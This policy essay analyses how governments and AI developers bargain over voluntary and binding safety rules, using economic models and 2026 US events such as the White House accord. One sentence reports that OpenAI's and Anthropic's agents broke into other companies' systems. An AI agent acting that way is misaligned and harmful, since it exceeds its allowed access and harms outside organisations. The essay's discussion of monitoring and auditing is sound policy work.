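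In the example, complying costs the developer 6 now. Suppose that breaking the agreement is certain to lead to a law that costs 9 later, and ignore lobbying. The developer then breaks the agreement if it discounts future costs by more than a third. Frontier developers plausibly discount heavily, since a model can lose its lead within months and a law can take years.

The regulator may also want weaker rules than the legislature does. The economist Lars Gårn Hansen warned that voluntary agreements can make society worse off, and found that giving the legislature an effective veto reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. In Hansen's model, as Glachant describes it, a politically biased regulator makes a deal with the polluter, while a legislature that cares about everyone's welfare could still step in. When the regulator's and polluter's interests align, the deal suits them both and the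 public loses the stronger law.

Some empirical evidence suggests that threats are important. *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation*, a study of US environmental policy, found that voluntary commitments did little to reduce emissions, while the threat of regulation reduced them significantly. Segerson's (2018) review of the field, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars who argue that voluntary approaches work best with a strong threat behind them. Regulators can measure many emissions directly but have no equally good measure of how safe a model is. A developer under threat could therefore respond with reports and committees that look impressive but reduce little risk.

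### Punishing only those who promised

A strong threat can also do harm if the law turns out to be bad. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. They used a model of an AI race to compare sanctions on all risky development with sanctions only on developers that had promised to be safe.

In the model, two teams race for a large prize. Taking safety precautions lowers a team's payoff in every round. A team that skips them avoids this loss and moves faster, but risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained. Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 teams in which the less successful tend to copy the more successful.

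The best outcome depends on the risk of disaster, *r*. In their main example, skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast. Two careless teams together then do better than two careful ones if:

*(1 − r) × 1.5 > 1*

This holds when *r* is below one third. A careless team can also beat a careful rival to the prize, which makes carelessness tempting even at much higher risks. The result is three zones:

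- Below a risk of about 33%, teams skip precautions, and they are collectively better off for it.
- Between about 33% and 78%, they would be better off if everyone took precautions, but carelessness spreads anyway.
- Above about 78%, teams take precautions without any outside pressure.

Only the middle zone needs regulation. A regulator that punishes all careless teams also suppresses useful risk-taking in the low-risk zone, and it usually can't tell in advance which zone a new technology is in.

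Han and colleagues let teams promise each other to take precautions. The promise takes effect only if both teams make it. If a team breaks it, either the other team or an outside institution punishes that team by slowing it down. A team that punishes the other also loses some speed itself. A team that openly refuses to promise is not punished.

With this option, teams in the low-risk zone mostly refuse to promise and take risks, which is the better outcome there. In the middle zone, when punishment is weak or costly, careless development is less common than under punishment alone. Han and colleagues explain that teams willing to promise also skip precautions when the other team refuses, so a refuser can't exploit a careful rival. If the talks fail, the refuser races against another careless team. Sanctions by an outside institution gave similar results.

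The sanction must still be severe enough to deter cheating. When punishing a cheater slowed the punisher as much as it slowed the cheater, some teams promised safety and then broke that promise.

The model's biggest limitation for public policy is that it leaves out the public. A disaster destroys only the careless team's own gains, which is why a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable in the model. If outsiders could be hurt, the low-risk zone would shrink, perhaps to almost nothing for the dangers that worry AI regulators. The model also assumes that the other team or the institution always detects a broken promise. It covers only promises between two teams, and Han and colleagues leave agreements among many teams to future work. Their results come from simulations in which teams imitate each other, so they don't show how a few large companies with lawyers and lobbyists would negotiate.

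The model supports sanctioning developers that break a promise they chose to make. It gives much weaker support for exempting developers that made no promise, because that conclusion depends on ignoring the harm to outsiders.

### The United States in 2026

American developers and federal officials negotiated repeatedly in 2026 as the chance of a binding rule rose and fell. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic dated from 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute.

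In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. The day before, news reports had said the administration was considering a mandatory review of new models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, but it had no permanent legal standing and the new agreements were voluntary.

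The mandatory review did not follow. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before a release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) compared the order with those drafts and described it as friendlier to business. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) compared it with Trump's first months in office, when he ordered officials to end his predecessor's AI rules, by which measure the government had become more cautious. But to a developer deciding in June what to concede, a binding rule looked less likely than it had in May.

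The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing new models in early August. An official confirmed this to CBS News for *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but gave no details. On September 9, a coalition of advocates was still asking the president to publish it, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether developers conceded anything new. This also weakens one of the few ways to enforce a voluntary promise, since journalists can't criticise a company for breaking terms they haven't seen.

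#### The Senate talks

The most serious threat of a federal law came from the Senate. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. It would create a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products to prevent such risks. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reports that the negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in federal court. Like a House bill, the draft offered developers preemption, which here would override some state laws on the same risks.

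A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, or send in government auditors. The negotiators had not published a text and disagreed over who would run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had publicly raised concerns about the talks, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026).

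Several events that month made a law look unlikely. On September 14, Trump said that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he wouldn't sign a new bill. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) describes how, two days later, Senator Rand Paul blocked a separate bill by John Kennedy that would have required developers to build a "kill switch" into advanced models. Kennedy had asked for unanimous consent, so a single objection was enough to stop the bill, and the episode gives little indication of how many senators supported him.

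By September 29, the main talks had stalled. Cruz said any markup (the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it) would have to wait until after the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

#### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House accord that same day. It commits them to four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities, including cyber, biological and chemical ones, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
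- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord sets no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). It also doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a common test method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Companies will develop shared standards in regular meetings.

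The accord asks for much less than the Senate draft did.

| | Senate draft | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Design models to prevent catastrophic risks | Set up internal controls and have others check them |
| Who checks | Commerce secretary and government auditors | Internal team, board committee and an auditor the company hires |
| Power to block a release | Yes, with a right to go to court | No |
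| State AI laws | Overrides some | Leaves them in place |

Some of this requires very little change from the companies, because frontier developers already ran their own tests and OpenAI already had a board safety committee under its agreement with California. The bargaining model predicts light commitments like these when a law looks unlikely. If the chance of a law is 10%, the developer in the example accepts any agreement that places a burden of less than 0.9 on it.

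The accord says its measures might later become law, and the government has kept working on the question. On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days, until around February 2027, to recommend what role the federal government should play, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force also told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

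Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature. If he vetoes a bill, Congress needs two thirds of the votes in each house to override him.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the accord's first deadlines, which the White House published on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, it should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

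### Did the threat of a law produce the accord?

The order of events fits the theory fairly well. Developers expanded voluntary testing while the press was reporting on a mandatory review, and they signed the accord the same month senators were discussing a power to block models. The accord addresses some of the same issues as the Senate draft but omits the parts developers would find most burdensome.

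But the timing is weaker evidence than it first appears. Five companies can hardly have negotiated testing agreements in one day, so the May news reports didn't cause those agreements. The companies may have known about the plan earlier, or the administration may have been preparing both policies at once. And if the accord was a response to the Senate talks, the companies signed it on the day those talks were publicly at a standstill. They may have signed because they were worried about the next Congress, or because the accord committed them to little and pleased the president.

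The president's preferences make it especially hard to isolate the effect of the threat of a law. Trump negotiated the accord with the companies and could also veto any law that would replace it. By suggesting that he wouldn't sign a bill, he gave the companies less to lose by refusing his terms. A president who wanted strict commitments would have had reason to keep the threat credible. The terms might therefore be weak because a law was unlikely or because the White House wanted self-policing, as in Hansen's model, and the accord would look the same in either case.

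By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a public warning about extinction. These events could have pushed senators towards a bill and companies towards an accord without either causing the other. Anthropic also had two lawsuits pending in a dispute with the Pentagon, which gave it a separate reason to want better relations with Washington. The threat of a law also doesn't explain why Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but didn't sign the accord, since a federal law could have covered Microsoft too.

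The December deadlines are weak evidence that the threat of a law moved the companies. They came after the elections had made a law more likely, but an accord with no dates needed some eventually, and the task force was already at work. The companies also accepted no new penalties, no government-chosen auditor and no power to block a release. A better test could come in 2027 if a bill in Congress gains enough support to survive a veto. If the companies accept any of those terms soon afterward, and not before, the case that the threat matters will be much stronger.

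## Do payments and other concessions help the parties agree?

When a law looks unlikely, as it did in September 2026, a developer that would lose 6 from a safety standard will refuse the standard unless it gets something in return. Cash is the simplest thing to offer, but most of what a public authority can give an AI company is not cash.

### What each side can give

The rules below are those of the United States.

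| What the state can give | Who can grant it | Does it need a legislature? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | An agency with a budget for that purpose | Yes, unless the budget already exists |
| Tax credits | Congress or a state legislature | Yes |
| Protection from private lawsuits | Congress or a state legislature | Yes |
| Legal certainty | An agency or attorney general, for its own enforcement | No |
| Faster permits | The agency that issues them | Only to drop a legal requirement |
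| Government contracts | The agency that buys | Usually not, but bidding rules apply |
| Time on state-owned computers | The agency that runs them | Only to pay for new machines |

Concessions are simpler for the developer, whose management can let outside testers in, share information, pay for audits and delay a release without asking any legislature. Audit fees are slightly harder to arrange, because a US agency generally has to pass money it receives to the Treasury unless a statute lets it keep the money. A developer therefore usually pays an auditor directly, which makes the auditor financially dependent on the company it is checking.

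Congress controls some of the most valuable concessions, including preemption, so a president or agency can only promise to ask for them. Congress can address this by authorizing an agency in advance to grant a concession. The SAFETY Act of 2002, for example, limits the lawsuits that sellers of approved anti-terrorism technology can face over terrorist attacks, and the Department of Homeland Security decides which products qualify. A similar law for AI would let an agency offer liability protection to individual developers. Authorities can sometimes make large concessions without legislation, as California did when it agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring.

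The White House accord contains no obvious transfer to the companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Trump also supports the expansion of data centres (Hindustan Times), which is worth a lot to AI companies. But Microsoft presumably benefits from the same policy without having signed the accord, so the policy gave nobody a reason to sign.

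The best concessions are worth much more to the recipient than the giver loses by making them. Suppose a faster permit is worth 8 to the developer, while the public loses only 3 in staff time and scrutiny. If the authority offers the permit instead of cash, the total gain from the agreement in the earlier example rises from 4 to 9.

### The case for payments

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if two parties know their legal rights and can bargain and pay each other freely, they will settle on the outcome with the greatest total value, because whoever gains from it can compensate whoever loses. A payment can therefore satisfy the developer's participation constraint for any safety standard with a positive surplus.

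In Coase's argument, the law affects who pays but not whether the tests are run. Skipping the tests saves the developer 6 and costs the public 10. If the developer is free to release its model without testing, the public pays it to run the tests. If the developer needs the public's permission to skip them, it would have to pay the public at least 10, which is more than it would save, so it runs the tests.

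Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay's *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics* models two governments, one of which offers the other a policy and a payment that it can accept or reject. Without payments, the policy depends on how well each side would do if the talks failed. With payments, they always choose the policy with the greatest total value, and bargaining strength affects only the size of the payment.

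The same thing happens in the testing example. If the chance of a law is 25%, the developer accepts at most 2.25 weeks of testing without compensation. At 2.25 weeks, the public gets 3.75 and the developer gets −2.25. If the authority instead pays the developer 5 for the full six weeks, the public gets 5 and the developer gets −1, so both are better off.

Kennard and colleagues give an example from trade. In 2008 the World Trade Organization ruled against American cotton subsidies that hurt Brazilian exporters. The United States kept the subsidies and agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year. That settled the dispute between the two governments but did nothing for cotton farmers in other countries. A safety agreement could have the same flaw, since a government and a developer have little reason to consider the risks to people abroad.

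The argument also relies on each side knowing what the agreement is worth to the other, and on both of them keeping their promises.

### When neither side knows what the other would accept

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that private information can defeat even the best-designed negotiation. They studied a seller and a buyer who each know only their own value for an object. In a safety negotiation, the developer is the seller and the standard is the object. The theorem applies when:

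- the two values are independent, and each could fall anywhere within a known range
- the ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure in advance that the deal is worthwhile
- both sides take part voluntarily
- no outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can ensure that the parties make every worthwhile deal and no others. A developer with low costs must earn at least as much by admitting this as by claiming high costs, and the authority needs a similar reward for admitting that it values the standard highly. The surplus is too small to pay for both rewards.

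Suppose the developer's cost and the public's benefit are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12. Each side writes down a price, and if the authority's offer is at least as high as the developer's demand, they settle halfway between the two. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that, for values spread evenly like this, no procedure produces a larger expected gain. But both sides shade their prices. In equilibrium, the developer asks for two thirds of its cost plus 3, and the authority offers two thirds of the benefit plus 1.

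| Benefit | Cost | Authority offers | Developer asks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 7.67 | 7 | Deal at 7.33 |
| 10 | 8 | 7.67 | 8.33 | No deal, although the surplus is 2 |

The parties agree only if the benefit exceeds the cost by at least 3. About 44% of worthwhile deals fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the parties lose only about 16% of the possible gains. An outside subsidy could secure these deals too, but it would have to average 2 per negotiation, as much as the parties would gain on average if every worthwhile deal went through.

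The theorem is less of a problem for a standard that everyone agrees is worth far more than it costs. If the benefit is certainly above 10 and the cost certainly below 8, both parties gain at a price of 9. The theorem matters most for standards that may not be worth their cost, and the parties are also most likely to miss agreements that would produce only a small gain.

An authority could avoid haggling by offering every developer the same fixed terms, such as a faster permit in exchange for six weeks of outside testing. Nobody gains by exaggerating, because the terms won't change. In the example above, a fixed price of 6 captures 75% of the possible gains, compared with 84% for the best procedure. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) found that a fixed price loses at most half the possible gains if the median cost is below the median benefit. But a fixed price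 works less well for a package of tests, audits and delays. *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) proved that the impossibility returns when the parties trade several units or several kinds of goods.

Kennard and colleagues found that payments can make the parties less likely to agree when one side doesn't know how well the other would do without a deal. A negotiator who loses little by making policy concessions may make a more generous offer when it can't use money.

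### Delay as a bargaining tactic

In *Harmonization and Side Payments in Political Cooperation* (2007), the economist Bård Harstad derives conditions under which two governments do better if they ban payments from their negotiations, because payments would delay agreement. In an earlier version of the model, from his 2003 thesis, *Organizing Cooperation*, two regions share the work of cleaning up pollution. Each region places either a high or a low value on clean air, with equal probability, and only that region knows which. They take turns making offers, and either can wait as long as it likes before making one.

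An eager region loses more by waiting than a lukewarm one does, so a long enough wait proves that a region is lukewarm and deserves better terms. Suppose both regions must do equal shares of the work, and that this agreement is worth 4 to an eager region and 2 to a lukewarm one. If they can pay each other, an eager region pays a lukewarm one 1, which leaves each with 3. But an eager region facing another eager one could pretend to be lukewarm and end up with 5 instead of 4. To prevent this, a lukewarm region has to wait until the agreement has lost a fifth of its value, or two fifths if both regions are lukewarm.

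| Regions | Total value without payments | Total value with payments |
|---|---|---|
| Both eager | 8 | 8 |
| One eager, one lukewarm | 6 | 4.8 |
| Both lukewarm | 4 | 2.4 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

Even the lukewarm regions lose on average, because the delays cost them more than they gain from the payments.

In other versions of the model, payments do help. If the regions can divide the work unequally, one can pay the other to clean up wherever it does the most good. A region can also reveal its preferences by what it offers to buy, which reduces the need to wait. The results depend on how much the regions can gain by dividing the work unequally. If it makes no difference who does the work, they always do best to fix equal shares and ban payments.

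Harstad assumes that both regions gain from the equal-share agreement even without a payment. The developer in the testing example loses 6 without one, so a ban on payments would prevent the agreement. But if the chance of a law is at least two thirds, the developer would accept all six weeks without payment, and offering money would mostly give it a reason to stall. Payments therefore make the most sense when the threat of a law is weak. Harstad showed in a separate model that payments also affect whom each side sends to negotiate.

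### Rewarding developers that threaten to be unsafe

Suppose testing costs two developers 6 each. The first already runs the tests, while the second refuses to start without compensation. If the authority pays 8 to the second developer alone, the first ends up 8 behind its rival and has a reason to stop testing until it gets the same deal. If the authority pays both, it spends 16 and gets new tests from only one.

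People sometimes pay others not to harm them. *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict* (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2013) cites a survey in which 42% of rural Paraguayan households admitted giving gifts to potential thieves. It also mentions drug companies that pay rivals to delay cheaper generic versions.

A UN carbon market shows how such payments can backfire. Factories that made a common refrigerant could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the process creates as waste. The credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas. Some factories appear to have produced extra HFC-23 just to destroy it, and the EU banned the credits starting in 2013.

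An authority can reduce the problem by setting a minimum standard in law and paying only for what goes beyond it. It can also offer every developer the same terms, whatever each one threatens to do. A subsidy for safety spending works this way, although it also pays for some work that companies would have done anyway.

The effect of a subsidy also depends on who receives it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The supplier may spend too little on safety because its customers keep part of the benefit. Subsidizing the customers raises overall safety if they already invest in making the model safer; otherwise, the subsidy should go to the supplier. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result applies more to toxic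 answers and bad advice than to the dangers covered by the White House accord.

### What if someone breaks the promise?

Developers place less value on relief that a later government could withdraw. Poorer countries have similar reasons for doubt in climate negotiations, because rich countries have paid them billions less than promised. Ethan Kapstein, whose research is summarised by Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs, concludes that governments are more likely to keep promises that put little political or economic strain on them. He recommends thinking of side payments as a steady flow, since a country may need continuing reasons to stay in an agreement. Regular payments would also suit an AI safety agreement, because the authority could stop them if the developer stopped complying.

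A shift in bargaining power can also prevent an agreement. In one version of the model by Kennard and colleagues, one side knows that the other will be stronger later and will demand better terms. The side that is gaining strength can compensate the other by paying in advance. If the shift is too large for its budget, the two sides choose a worse policy, and if the shift is larger still, they don't agree at all. A developer whose models are improving quickly may be the side gaining strength, since the government may need it more in two years than it does now.

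#### An experiment on binding and non-binding payments

Kimbrough and Sheremeta tested how much it matters whether a payment binds the person who accepts it. They recruited 104 students at a private American university. Over 30 rounds, each student competed against randomly chosen, anonymous opponents for a prize of 60. Both players spent money to win, and each player's chance of winning equalled their share of the total spending. Neither got back what they spent, so the contest roughly resembles lobbying or a lawsuit.

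One group played the contest without payment offers. In the other two groups, one player could first offer the other a payment to stay out. In one of these, accepting was binding, so the payer won the prize without competing. In the other, the recipient could take the money and compete anyway.

If players care only about money, each should spend 15 in the contest and expect to earn 15. A binding offer of 15 should therefore always succeed. Nobody should make a non-binding offer, because the recipient would keep the money and fight.

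| | No payments | Non-binding | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted joint earnings | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Actual joint earnings | 1.4 | 18.7 | 42.8 |
| Average offer | None possible | 11.0 | 26.2 |
| Pairs that avoided the contest | None possible | 14% | 68% |

Binding payments helped most, but recipients still rejected 32.5% of the offers. The average rejected offer was 23.3, even though players who went on to fight earned only about 3.5. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that some people enjoy winning for its own sake, or resent an unequal split when the other player was randomly given the right to make offers.

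Non-binding payments did better than the theory predicted. Only 39% of their benefit came from pairs that avoided the contest. The other 61% came from players who still fought but spent less, perhaps because they took the offer as a sign of goodwill.

The players were students who earned an average of $22, so the sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to companies and governments. A company with a board and shareholders may be less willing to turn down a good offer out of pride. It also deals with the same authority repeatedly, unlike the anonymous players, so it has more to lose by breaking a promise. The experiment tested only the recipient's promise, since the payer handed over the money first. The closest parallel is a developer that receives regulatory relief and then skips the tests. The results support making the developer's side of such a bargain enforceable, but also suggest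 that an unenforceable offer can make a conflict less expensive.

### Paying auditors to find problems

A government can also pay the people who check developers' work. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which the government licenses private regulators, in effect auditors with some enforcement powers, and requires every AI company to use one. Good auditing costs more than bad auditing, so the government has to make it worth the extra cost to the regulators.

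Bova and colleagues recommend paying auditors by default and taking the money back if they miss unsafe work, rather than paying a bounty for every unsafe company they catch. In their model, companies can see how much effort their auditor makes, and they behave safely only if the auditor is good. A good auditor would therefore find no unsafe companies and earn no bounty.

In the main example, good auditing costs 1 and catches 60% of unsafe companies, while bad auditing costs nothing and catches none. The payment is 1.2.

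| Auditor's choice | Companies' response | Auditor's profit with bounties | Auditor's profit with default payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good auditing | Work safely | −1 | 0.2 |
| Bad auditing | Cut corners | 0 | 0 |

Bad auditing is more profitable than good auditing under bounties, but default payments reverse this as long as the payment is larger than the extra cost of good auditing. In simulations where 50 auditors and 50 companies gradually imitated the most successful, bounties had almost no effect on safety. Default payments led many auditors to invest, but not all of them.

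The model assumes that the government can force companies to use an auditor and can later find out what the auditor missed. The second assumption is reasonable for an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which became public. An auditor that had approved OpenAI's test controls shortly before the attack would have lost its payment. But a dangerous flaw that never causes an incident may stay hidden, and a catastrophe would reveal the mistake too late. The scheme therefore needs the government to do some checking of its own, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge.

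Under the White House accord, by contrast, an auditor that reports serious problems may lose its client. A levy on all developers could fund the default payments instead, but a compulsory levy would require legislation.

### A fee on cooperation between developers

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a way for developers to fund safety research voluntarily. A Pigouvian tax charges people for the harm they cause to others. Kapelko's matchmaker is an organisation that arranges for rival developers to share computing power, data and some discoveries. These deals speed up AI development, so the matchmaker charges a fee equal to the expected harm from the extra speed and spends it on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

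Developers will use the matchmaker if its fee is smaller than both the gain from cooperating and the cost of arranging the same deal themselves. For example, if cooperation is worth 20 to two developers and arranging it themselves would cost 25, they would pay a fee of 10. They might later be tempted to bypass the matchmaker, and it would respond by excluding them from future deals.

The aim is to escape what the paper calls the Suicide Region, in which competition pushes developers to release a system even though its expected value, counting the risk of disaster, is negative. Kapelko proves that the fund eventually closes this region if deals continue at a steady rate and enough of the money produces safety research that doesn't also make AI more capable. When safety research starts from a low level, doubling the number of deals shortens the time this takes by only about 30%.

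If too much of the research also advances AI capabilities, arranging more deals doesn't help. In a stricter version of the model, arranging enough deals is counterproductive even if only a little of the research advances capabilities. Kapelko suggests funding only projects whose results have a low measured correlation with general capabilities, but accepts that the correlation probably can't be reduced to zero.

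A more basic difficulty is that the fee has to rise in proportion to the damage a disaster would cause, while the gain from sharing computers and data stays the same. If the possible damage is large enough, no developer will pay the fee. That would prevent harmful deals, but the fund would receive nothing, and the developers would go on racing. The proposal therefore works best for moderate risks, although Kapelko designed it for a race that could end in catastrophe.

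## Should safety be negotiated alone or together with other issues?

An authority that cannot offer money can still compensate a developer by conceding on another issue. This is an example of issue linkage, which means settling two or more issues in one package so that a gain on one offsets a loss on another. Whoever sets up the talks has to decide whether the parties may add outside issues, whether they settle everything together or one issue at a time, and whether the authority proposes a single standard or a menu of options.

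### Trading a safety standard for a national rule

In the running example, the public gains 10 from the safety standard and the developer loses 6. The negotiation could also include a single national rule to replace the patchwork of state laws. The developer would gain 7 from that rule, and the public would lose 3 because some state protections would disappear. Neither side can pay the other, and no law is pending.

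| Proposal | Public | Developer | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard alone | 10 | −6 | 4 | Developer refuses |
| National rule alone | −3 | 7 | 4 | Authority refuses |
| Both together | 7 | 1 | 8 | Both accept |

Each side gives up something that the other values more. But the developer gains only 1, so it would walk away if the standard cost slightly more than expected.

If the parties can also bargain over the length of the testing, Nash's product rule shortens it from six weeks to 4.4. The public then gains 4.33 and the developer 2.6, and their combined gain falls from 8 to 6.93. An authority that wants the full six weeks would do better to present the package as a take-it-or-leave-it offer, if it can do so credibly.

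### How a package can go wrong

The table covers only the developer and the public as the federal authority sees it. Suppose the national rule causes a further loss of 9 for people in states with strong laws, and the federal negotiators ignore it. The two sides still gain 7 and 1 and sign the deal, but the country as a whole is worse off by 1.

A package can also block proposals that nobody opposes. Suppose it includes money for a federal testing centre, worth 2 to the public and 1 to the developer. If the authority then decides that the national rule would cost the public 13 instead of 3, the package is worth −1 to the public and the authority rejects it. The testing centre loses its funding too, although both sides would have accepted it separately.

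Finally, a broader package usually needs more approvals. If a bill has to pass eight committees and has an independent 90% chance in each, it has a 43% chance of passing them all. At 80% per committee, the chance is 17%. Committee decisions aren't fully independent, since party leaders can push a bill through several at once, but each committee can delay the bill or demand changes.

### Does the order of the issues matter?

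In *The Importance of the Agenda in Bargaining*, Fershtman (1990) studied two parties that take turns making offers and settle two issues in a fixed order. Each party knows the other's preferences, and delay hurts both. Fershtman found that each party prefers to start with the issue that matters least to itself and most to its opponent.

A party that has already won something valuable is in a hurry to collect it. An authority that cares mainly about safety should want to settle preemption first, as long as preemption takes effect only when the safety terms do. The developer then loses money every week it spends arguing about tests. If Congress instead passed preemption as a separate law, the developer would already have what it wanted and could refuse the tests.

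*Multi-Issue Bargaining with Endogenous Agenda* (Inderst, 2000) models parties who choose which issues to include in each offer. If every issue benefits both sides, they settle everything together. If some issues help one side and hurt the other, the model has several possible outcomes, some with long delays. The standard and the national rule each help one side and hurt the other, so letting the parties build a package doesn't guarantee a quick deal.

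Rules that forbid package deals can cause delay too. *Agenda Restrictions in Multi-Issue Bargaining* (In and Serrano, 2004) finds that when each offer must cover only one of the remaining issues, many outcomes are possible, including inefficient ones. Like the models of Fershtman and Inderst, this model assumes two fully informed parties. None of the three models includes state governments that lose from the deal, or a developer that hides its costs.

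#### Linking many decisions to limit false claims

Linking decisions can help when one side hides its costs. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) proposed limiting how many times a party can make each claim. Suppose an authority is considering ten safeguards and will waive any that are too expensive. Each is equally likely to be cheap or expensive for the developer, and only the developer knows which. If the authority asks about each safeguard separately, the developer calls all ten expensive. If the developer may use that label only five times, it will want to save the label for the safeguards that really are expensive.

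The budget won't always match the true number of expensive safeguards, which may be four or seven. With ten safeguards, the developer has to mislabel about 12% of them on average. With 100, the figure falls to 4%. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that the outcome approaches full efficiency as the number of linked decisions grows.

The proof requires the decisions to be independent and the authority to know how often each answer should occur. Neither condition fits frontier AI well. A developer short of security engineers may find all ten safeguards expensive, and regulators have little data on what a typical safeguard costs. The method would suit a long list of small, routine requirements better than a few major ones.

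### One standard or a menu?

An authority that doesn't know what a developer will accept can offer it a choice. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) models a proposer who wants to change a policy and a second party who can veto the change. The two disagree about how far to go, and the proposer doesn't know the second party's ideal policy. Neither can pay the other, and a veto leaves the current policy in place.

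Suppose the authority wants six weeks of outside testing. The developer wants some testing too, perhaps to reassure customers, and its ideal is equally likely to be two, four or six weeks. It rejects any offer further from its ideal than no testing would be, so a developer whose ideal is two weeks accepts up to four.

| Authority's offer | Ideal of 2 weeks | Ideal of 4 weeks | Ideal of 6 weeks | Average |
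|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks only | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Four weeks only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Any length from zero to six | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Any length from four to six | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4.67 |

A four-week minimum for testing, which developers are free to exceed, is better than any single fixed length. It keeps the reluctant developer in the deal and still allows the extra testing that a more willing one would accept.

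Kartik and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the best menu sets a minimum and allows any choice from there up to the proposer's ideal. The minimum should be lower if the proposer is more averse to risk, and higher if the two sides are more likely to agree. The proposer may do best with no minimum at all when strict ideals are rarer than lenient ones, and sometimes does best with a single demand.

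The result depends on the developer wanting some testing. In the running example, testing costs the developer money and brings it no benefit, so the developer would always choose the shortest option. A menu of different safeguards that protect the public equally well avoids this problem. Suppose three developers face a 50% chance of a law that would cost each of them 9, so each accepts a burden of up to 4.5. Each safeguard below is worth 10 to the public.

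| Safeguard | Cost to developer A | Cost to developer B | Cost to developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of outside testing | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Gradual release to selected customers | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Outside inspectors on site | 8 | 9 | 4 |

If the authority chose one safeguard for all three developers, only one of them would agree, whichever safeguard it chose. If each developer could pick from the list, all three would agree, and the authority would not need to know their costs.

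The main difficulty is ensuring that the safeguards are equivalent. If gradual release were worth only 3 to the public and cost every developer 2, all three would choose it. Researchers can't yet measure safety well enough to rule this out, so the authority would need to review the list regularly and remove weak options. Letting companies sign the EU's code of practice by chapter is riskier, because the chapters cover different subjects and can't replace one another.

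### Preemption with no safety standard in return

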